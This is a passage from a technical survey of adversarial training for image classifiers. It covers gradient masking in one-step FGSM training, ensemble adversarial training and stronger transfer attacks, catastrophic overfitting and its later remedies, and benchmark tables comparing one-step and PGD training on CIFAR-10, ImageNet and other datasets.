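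The one-step changes had also become less aligned with the multi-step changes. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

They also counted how many mutually perpendicular changes, all roughly aligned with the gradient, would fool each network on a given image. At budgets of 10/256 or more, they found none for the adversarially trained network on about 80% of the images. On most of the others they found at least 90, out of the search's maximum of 100. An average over all images hides this split between images that appear safe and images that are extremely vulnerable.

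### The random-step attack

To get away from the sharp curvature, Tramèr and colleagues put a random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α·sign(random noise)

altered image = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓ′L(θ, x′, y))

The attack sets the size of its random step, α, to half the budget ε, so the two steps together stay within the budget, and it still computes only one gradient. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/256, each pixel first moves by 8/256 in a random direction and then by 8/256 in the gradient's direction. On average, half the pixels end up where they started. Against a linear model, this attack would move the score only half as far as FGSM does.

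The table gives error rates for a budget of 16/256. One of the first four rows has no attack, and the other three use white-box attacks that push each image towards the least likely label. The last row gives the worst result from a set of transfer attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
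| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 51.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 34.5% |

Under the plain one-step attack, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6%, only 4.6 points higher than on clean images. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised it to 64.8%. This caused more errors than two gradient steps did, so a random first step was more effective than one along the gradient at the clean image. On Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were more effective.

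The random step also strengthened the attack on both ordinary networks. If their loss had been close to linear, the step should have weakened the attack. So the loss of an ordinary network also curves near the data, though less sharply, which is further evidence against a strict version of the linear explanation.

Adversarial examples transferred from other networks fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 up to 40.8% of the time. This contradicts Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that such a network might be fairly safe from an attacker who doesn't have its weights.

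Adversarial training also made the attack itself less effective. FGSM examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 an error of 30.8%, compared with 38.0% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3 and 19.6% on clean images. If the trained network had only learned to recognize FGSM patterns, its examples should have fooled a network that had never trained on them just as often.

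### MNIST and two exceptions

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The table gives error rates after adversarial training, with the approximation ratio before and after it.

| Network | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Strongest transferred FGSM | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 17% to 0% |
| Convolutional, tanh | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% | 25% to 0% |
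| Larger convolutional, no input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 23% to 1% |
| Same, with input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 25% to 8% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% | 49% to 16% |

The first network had an error rate of only 2.2% under FGSM, but transferred examples fooled it nearly five times as often and the random step nearly seven times as often.

Input dropout, which blanks out a random fifth of the pixels during training, prevented most of the damage in one design. That network had a higher FGSM error than the same design without input dropout, but neither the random step nor transferred examples fooled it more often than FGSM did. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that input dropout makes the training examples more varied. It brought only marginal benefits in the other three designs, and dropout in later layers did not help at all. They left input dropout out of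 their ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it greatly reduces accuracy there.

The other exception is the fully connected network. Tramèr and colleagues found it very close to linear and therefore less prone to the degenerate solution, which requires a loss that can curve sharply. But its approximation ratio still fell by two-thirds, so it didn't avoid the problem entirely.

Training on random-step examples did not solve the problem either. A convolutional network trained this way for 100 epochs classified more than 90% of random-step examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD.

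Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that multi-step training has the same flaw. They built an attack from the second derivatives of the loss and tested it on an MNIST network trained with max-norm PGD. Under an L2 limit of 4.0, the network's accuracy was 92.8% against ordinary PGD and 0.0% against their attack. But within the max-norm limit used in training, their attack was barely stronger than PGD, and accuracy was 91.3% against theirs and 92.5% against PGD. The network had met its training objective but was not robust to a different kind of change. The L2 limit was also large, since Goodfellow had found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. Li and colleagues did not see the effect on CIFAR-10.

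### Training on other networks' examples

Because training can weaken the attack by changing the network's weights, one remedy is to compute the attack on fixed weights. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples computed on other networks that are already trained. For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half the images with one-step examples computed on it. The fixed networks' gradients can be computed in advance, so a batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary one-step adversarial training. But the networks needed more passes over the data, with 280 epochs for Inception v3 compared with 187 in the 2016 work.

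| Training of Inception v3 | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Strongest transfer attack | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

The transfer attacks came from networks that were not used in training. Ensemble training reduced their success by about seven points but raised clean error by up to 2.2 points. For Inception ResNet v2, the strongest transfer attack caused 27.0% error after ensemble training and 34.5% after one-step adversarial training.

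The white-box one-step error rose partly because the gradients had become useful again, as the approximation ratio shows, so the increase is not necessarily a loss of robustness. Two gradient steps also now raised the error more than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected. The network with three fixed partners had also trained on fewer of its own adversarial examples, since it generated them in only a quarter of the batches.

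Useful gradients also help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues reported that white-box iterative and random-step attacks did about as much damage after ensemble adversarial training as after one-step adversarial training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that, under its strongest white-box attacks, the ensemble-trained network had an ImageNet accuracy of 1.3%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

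Vivek and Babu found the same weakness in smaller experiments. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, three ensemble-trained networks kept 7.1%, 0.9% and 3.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while a PGD-trained network kept 47.9%. On MNIST, the ensemble-trained networks kept at most 0.34%, but Li and colleagues reported 90.2% for ensemble training under max-norm PGD. That gap is too large to be chance, and a stronger attack during training could explain it.

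Ensemble training worked as intended against simple transfer attacks. In Vivek and Babu's CIFAR-10 tests, ensemble-trained networks had 80% to 89% accuracy on adversarial examples made from two ordinary networks, about the same as the PGD-trained network. Their clean accuracy was more than six points higher than the PGD-trained network's.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Tramèr and colleagues proved that ensemble training limits the error under a future transfer attack, provided that the attack is not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. The guarantee therefore depends on which attacks are developed later.

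The first test was a public competition at the NIPS conference in 2017, where other teams attacked the defences without seeing their weights. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Its clean accuracy on the competition's deliberately easy images was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the top final entries built on it. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, altered images at random before passing them to the released network.

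Kannan and colleagues soon found a stronger transfer attack. They trained a network on multi-step examples and penalized differences between its raw scores for clean and altered versions of an image, a method called adversarial logit pairing. Multi-step examples made with this network cut the ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspected that the attack worked because its source network had trained on multi-step examples, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had tested only against sources whose adversarial training, if any, used one or two steps.

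Later attackers did not need a defended network to craft their examples. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, observed that defended networks rely on different parts of an image from ordinary ones, so an example tuned to one ordinary network often fails against a defended one. They looked for a change that would work on many slightly shifted copies of the image, and approximated this by blurring the gradient. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, instead averaged gradients over blurred and shrunken copies of the image.

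| Attack, computed on ordinary networks only | Inception v3, two fixed partners | Inception v3, three fixed partners | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, from one Inception v3 | 15.6% | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Dong and colleagues' best, from one Inception v3 | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, with an older scaling method, from one Inception v3 | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
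| Dong and colleagues' best, from four networks together | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The figures are error rates on sets of 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Dong and colleagues used the easy competition images, so their FGSM error rates are lower than those from 2017, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Networks that resisted FGSM examples from one source misclassified about four in five examples from the strongest attack in the table.

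The 2017 evaluation underestimated transfer attacks because FGSM was the strongest one in its suite. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks more than a hundred newer methods, some of them much stronger. Plain iterative examples made on ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.6% of the time but fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. FGSM examples fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time, and examples from one of the better recent attacks fooled it 84.6% of the time. The benchmark also found that some published attacks fail to beat older baselines under equal conditions, so the gains reported in individual attack papers warrant some caution.

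### Gradient masking in other defences

Gradient masking also occurs outside one-step training, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a general flaw in defences. An attacker who cannot get useful gradients from a network can query it for labels, train a substitute model on those labels, and use the substitute's gradients to attack the original. With 800 queries to each, this attack fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.2% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.9% of the time, at an ε of 0.3.

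The same attack defeated defensive distillation, which trains a network on softened output probabilities to make it less sensitive to small input changes. FGSM failed when Papernot and colleagues computed it on the distilled network but succeeded when they computed it on a substitute network.

They also tested FGSM training on MNIST. When attacked at ε = 0.3, a network trained at ε = 0.15 misclassified 10.1% of the FGSM examples computed from its own gradients and 38.5% of those computed from the substitute's. A network trained at ε = 0.3 misclassified 0.9% and 1.3%. The researchers concluded that training on larger changes blocks the transfer attack, but the MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues, also with training at 0.3, show that this was too optimistic.

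*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences whose design guarantees gradient masking, whereas one-step training produces it through the weights. Some of these defences include an operation with no useful derivative, some add randomness, and some chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can work around each obstacle. If a defence cleans up an image before classifying it, for example, the cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can run the cleaning step as usual but compute the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

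Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were claimed, without a proof, to be secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. PGD training, one of the two exceptions, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The study left out ensemble adversarial training because that defence was claimed to resist only attackers without access to the weights.

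Adversarial logit pairing, the method behind the strong transfer attack on ensemble training, also proved weak. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% white-box accuracy on ImageNet, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced it to 0.1% at the same budget of 16/255.

### Tests that expose masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each a result that a sound attack should not produce. Every sign occurs in either one-step training or the one-pixel example.

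| Warning sign | Why it points to a poor attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | More steps allow a better search | Adversarial Inception v3: 64.8% error with a random step and one gradient, 58.3% with two gradients |
| A transfer attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker could use the transferred examples | Same network: 40.8% against 26.6% for the one-step attack |
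| Unlimited changes do not fool the network every time | The attacker could erase the image | Shaham and colleagues: 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7 |
| Random search finds examples that gradients miss | Gradients should be better than guessing | The one-pixel image: random points to the right have a high loss |
| A larger budget does not raise the error | It includes every smaller change | Kurakin and colleagues: accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.5% as ε grew from 2 to 8 |

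*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) states that more iterations should make an attack more successful. Vivek and Babu found that the loss on FGSM examples rose steadily with ε for a PGD-trained network but not for an FGSM-trained one.

The simplest test for a network trained on one-step examples is an iterative attack with many steps, because the masking usually affects only a small region around each image. The warning signs matter more when a defence also appears to stop iterative attacks.

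Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues said that the signs may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) responded in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with a counterexample, a defence that injects random noise into the network.

Researchers also still overlook existing tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two of them would have given strong evidence of masking in a newer defence. One was simply to plot the loss around an image. The loss surface was full of spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices made it much smoother, but it still had a pronounced local minimum that could trap a gradient attack.

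## Can training on one-step attacks be made to work?

One-step adversarial training can work at moderate perturbation budgets if it includes additions that the 2014 method lacked. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods of 2026 produce models about as robust as those from iterative training, in roughly half the time. Without such additions, robustness can vanish within one epoch, and some additions that work on one dataset fail on another.

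One-step training is worth pursuing because it needs less computation. A seven-step attack computes seven input gradients before each weight update, so training on it needs eight gradients per image, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, put the time for Mądry and colleagues' original seven-step training on CIFAR-10 at about 83 hours on one graphics card.

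### A random start and a longer step

Wong and colleagues changed FGSM training in two ways. They moved each pixel by a random amount, drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, before computing the gradient, and they took a step of 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. They then moved any pixel that had changed by more than ε back to the limit.

Tramèr and colleagues had already trained on random-step examples without success, but they had split the budget equally between the random step and the gradient step. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, Wong and colleagues trained each variant with ten random seeds. Tramèr's version averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Changing only the random start raised the average to 72.9%, and also lengthening the step to ε raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

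The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. All the networks used the same fast training schedule.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
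| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their method was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported under a weaker attack, but PGD training with the same schedule was 4.6 points better. Much of the speed came from the schedule, which used a varying learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic, both borrowed from a competition in fast ordinary training. With those techniques, reaching 45% accuracy under PGD took 6 minutes with FGSM and 17 minutes with seven-step PGD, so the one-step attack itself made training nearly three times as fast.

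On ImageNet they compared their method with "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and others proposed in 2019. Free training replays each batch several times and uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the alterations. With a budget of 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD and free training reached 43.3%. With 4/255, they reached 30.2% and 31.1% respectively. FGSM training took 12 hours and free training took 52.

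Because gradient masking had made earlier one-step results look better than they were, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with an exact method that proves whether any allowed change can fool the network. With a budget of 0.1, they verified robustness on 96.8% of digits after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. At 0.3 the calculation was too large to finish, so they had only the accuracy against PGD attacks, which was 88.8% after FGSM training and 89.9% after PGD training.

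### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. An FGSM-trained network first becomes moderately robust to PGD. Then, over an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on its training images, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. They suggested that this explained why earlier researchers had found FGSM training useless, since anyone who tested only the finished network would have missed the robust phase.

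The collapse is easy to detect because it affects training images too. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended too soon.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one collapse in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so a single step had been raising the loss nearly as much as PGD did.

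### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by altering PGD training so that every pixel ended at +ε or −ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The variety was therefore unnecessary, at least when the attack took several steps.

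Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the alteration. Some pixels start out on one side of the original value and step back across it, so they end up less than ε away. For an image with n pixel values and a step of size α, the typical L2 length of the alteration is at most

√n × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε√n, whereas plain FGSM always moves the full ε√n. The formula also gives ε√n at α = 2ε, the step size at which random-start training collapsed in the table above.

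Step length matters because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. Shortening the step to 0.89 of its length cuts that error by about a fifth. If the random start helps only by shortening the step, a shorter step without randomness should work equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255 and got 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with plain FGSM at 8/255. All three runs used early stopping.

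A shorter step makes the problem appear at a larger budget but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255. At 10/255, random-start training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a shallow network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at a budget of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. A tiny random change to the image then switched many of the filter's ReLU units on or off, which changed the input gradient. They measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there. Deleting that filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep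 networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Rewarding gradients that agree

GradAlign, the regularizer that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

λ × average of [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is a random change within the budget, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The cosine does not depend on the size of the gradients, so GradAlign penalizes changes in their direction but not a steep loss, whereas the gradient penalties that approximate the 2014 objective do penalize steepness.

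The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Two-step PGD training still collapsed in some runs at 16/255. GradAlign trailed ten-step PGD by 2.4 points at the smaller budget and 4.3 at the larger one. On SVHN at 12/255, the gap was 14 points. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's robust accuracy fell to 44.5% at the smaller budget and 20.6% at the larger one, where PGD had overstated it by about eight points. GradAlign training also took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because it has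 to differentiate through the input gradient.

These experiments show that the 2014 method relies on the loss staying close to linear across the budget. The loss is close to linear at the start of training, but FGSM training can change that. In the 18-layer network, the alignment began at 0.85 and stood at 0.95 just before the collapse, then training on FGSM examples reduced it to 0.05 within one epoch.

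GradAlign prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that the loss of linearity is part of the cause and not just a symptom. The ImageNet results fit less well. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse there at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while random-start training collapsed at 6/255. This is the opposite of CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM training collapses at smaller perturbations than random-start training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't have enough computing power to repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

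### Other explanations of the collapse

Knowing that training breaks local linearity doesn't explain why it breaks so suddenly or why the network fails to recover. Later papers offer several answers.

*SORA* attributes the collapse to the fixed size of the training step. After a collapse at 8/255, the network was very accurate against FGSM steps of 6/255 but did badly against steps of 2/255. The loss had become low around the distance of the training examples but high between them and the original inputs, much as in the one-pixel example. *SORA* calls this "epsilon overfitting" and recommends varying the step size.

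Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observe that FGSM training collapses under a max-norm limit but not under an L2 limit. They attribute the collapse to concentrated gradients, in which a few pixels account for most of the slope. FGSM still moves every pixel by ε, so its step points well away from the gradient. Their remedy uses norms between L2 and the max norm, moving towards L2 when the gradient is concentrated. But their illustration compares an L2 limit of 32/255 with a max-norm limit of 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 allows steps about 14 times as long. The L2 network's stability could therefore come as much from its shorter steps as from their direction.

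*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes a compromised network give a particular answer. In this explanation, the network overfits to the pattern the attack adds. The explanation resembles the earlier account of label leaking.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead of the images. During plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, he saved the weights and a slowly changing running average of them every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout.

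Pan then measured the training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. So an almost flat path can connect a robust network to a degenerate one, and the training loss then does little to steer gradient descent back. This explains why training fails to recover, and it is compatible with any of the explanations of how the drift begins.

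There is some warning before the collapse. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness disappeared. *SORA* tracks a similar quantity with almost no extra computation, using gradients that one-step training already computes. In one run, that quantity began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A check once per epoch would usually miss both signals.

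### The later remedies

Most remedies change the attack's starting point, add a penalty to the loss or adjust the step. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. ELLE penalizes departures from linearity without GradAlign's second backward pass. FGSM-PCO treats training as a bi-level problem, in which optimizing the attack is a step within optimizing the weights. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalizes the combined change in the network's scores across a batch.

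You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and replace the loss. The usual loss is a convex function of the network's scores, which lets them bound the loss on the altered image from above:

clean loss + (change in scores) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the scores) + ¼ × (squared length of the change in scores)

Minimizing this bound also limits how far the scores can move, and they report that it makes existing one-step methods more robust. But the bound holds only for the altered image that the attack supplies, so training with a weak attack can still miss more harmful changes.

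After every epoch, Pan measures accuracy on held-out images under a ten-step PGD attack and, if it has dropped more than eight points below its best value, resets the weights to their average. The result can be sensitive to this threshold. On one seed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% with a threshold of eight points but 7.9% with ten, because the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already absorbed some of the damage. The reset does not prevent plain FGSM training from failing, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan applies it to a stronger one-step method with two penalties on the difference between the scores for clean and altered images. Without the reset, that method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs.

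### How close one step now comes

Papers on one-step training have often used different networks, schedules and attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented about twenty methods and trained each three times with the same network and 100-epoch schedule and no extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The last one-step row is Pan's method, which he trained under the same protocol with three or four seeds per dataset.

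| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 49 |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.5% | 20.0% | 11.2% | 50 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
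| Pan's penalties and reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

The one-step methods use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row, PGD training with averaged weights. Many of them beat PGD training without averaging, which reaches only 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Against PGD with averaging, LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and level on Tiny ImageNet, and Pan's method is level or slightly ahead everywhere.

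These one-step methods save less time than you would expect from the number of gradients they compute. LIET takes a little over a third of the time of PGD training on CIFAR-10, and Pan's method, which runs the network forward three times per batch, takes about half. GradAlign can take longer than the iterative training it is meant to replace. On Tiny ImageNet it took about 10 hours, against 8 for PGD.

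The table makes one-step training look safer than it is, because Pan and Yao keep whichever checkpoint did best against PGD on held-out images, which works like early stopping. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% only because this discards the collapsed weights. ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25 points, which is what one near-total failure in three runs would produce. NuAT and FGSM-PCO do well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the two harder datasets.

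PGD attacks also still overstate the robustness of some one-step methods. Under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the one-step method LIET scored 56.0% and PGD training with averaged weights scored 54.2%, but the order reversed under AutoAttack.

Pan's results rest on few runs. He saw no collapse in four CIFAR-10 runs, but he points out that this is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One run of his method without the reset lost its robustness on the test set while its accuracy on held-out images stayed high, and the reset would not have caught this kind of failure. He also had to choose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset.

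### Larger budgets and harder data

For networks trained from scratch, the evidence is strongest at 8/255, the only budget in the benchmark. One-step training with GradAlign can avoid collapse at 32/255, but its gap to ten-step PGD training was already wider at 16/255 than at 8/255.

One-step training is much easier to make work when it starts from a robust network. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took a vision transformer that others had already trained for robustness and adapted it to new sets of photographs. Plain FGSM, with no random start or penalty, didn't collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was on average 0.4 and 1.4 points lower, respectively, than with seven-step PGD training, and it took about a quarter of the time. Adding GradAlign gave no gain and made training take 51% longer.

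When Zhao and Bagchi retrained all the weights on Caltech256, FGSM training collapsed at 16/255. When they retrained only the final layer, it stayed stable up to 32/255, but at that budget the network was only about half as robust as its PGD-trained counterpart. They suggest that fixing most of the weights stops the network from reaching the degenerate solution. Their comparisons use ten-step PGD and the best epoch of each run, so they are more generous than the benchmark. The compute saving also leaves out the adversarial training that made the starting network robust.

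The dataset can matter as much as the perturbation budget. *SORA* tested one-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images whose classes lie closer together than those of CIFAR-10. Its own method uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, shortens the attack's step when the curvature is high, and then moves each pixel by a random fraction of that step. With a budget of 8/255, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, though one of the steadier methods in the benchmark, reached 1.9%, and plain FGSM reached 0.4%.

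That comparison used a single configuration for each method, which penalizes methods that need tuning. But the researchers also searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. A one-step recipe that works on CIFAR-10 therefore may not work on a new dataset, and an iterative attack is needed to check.
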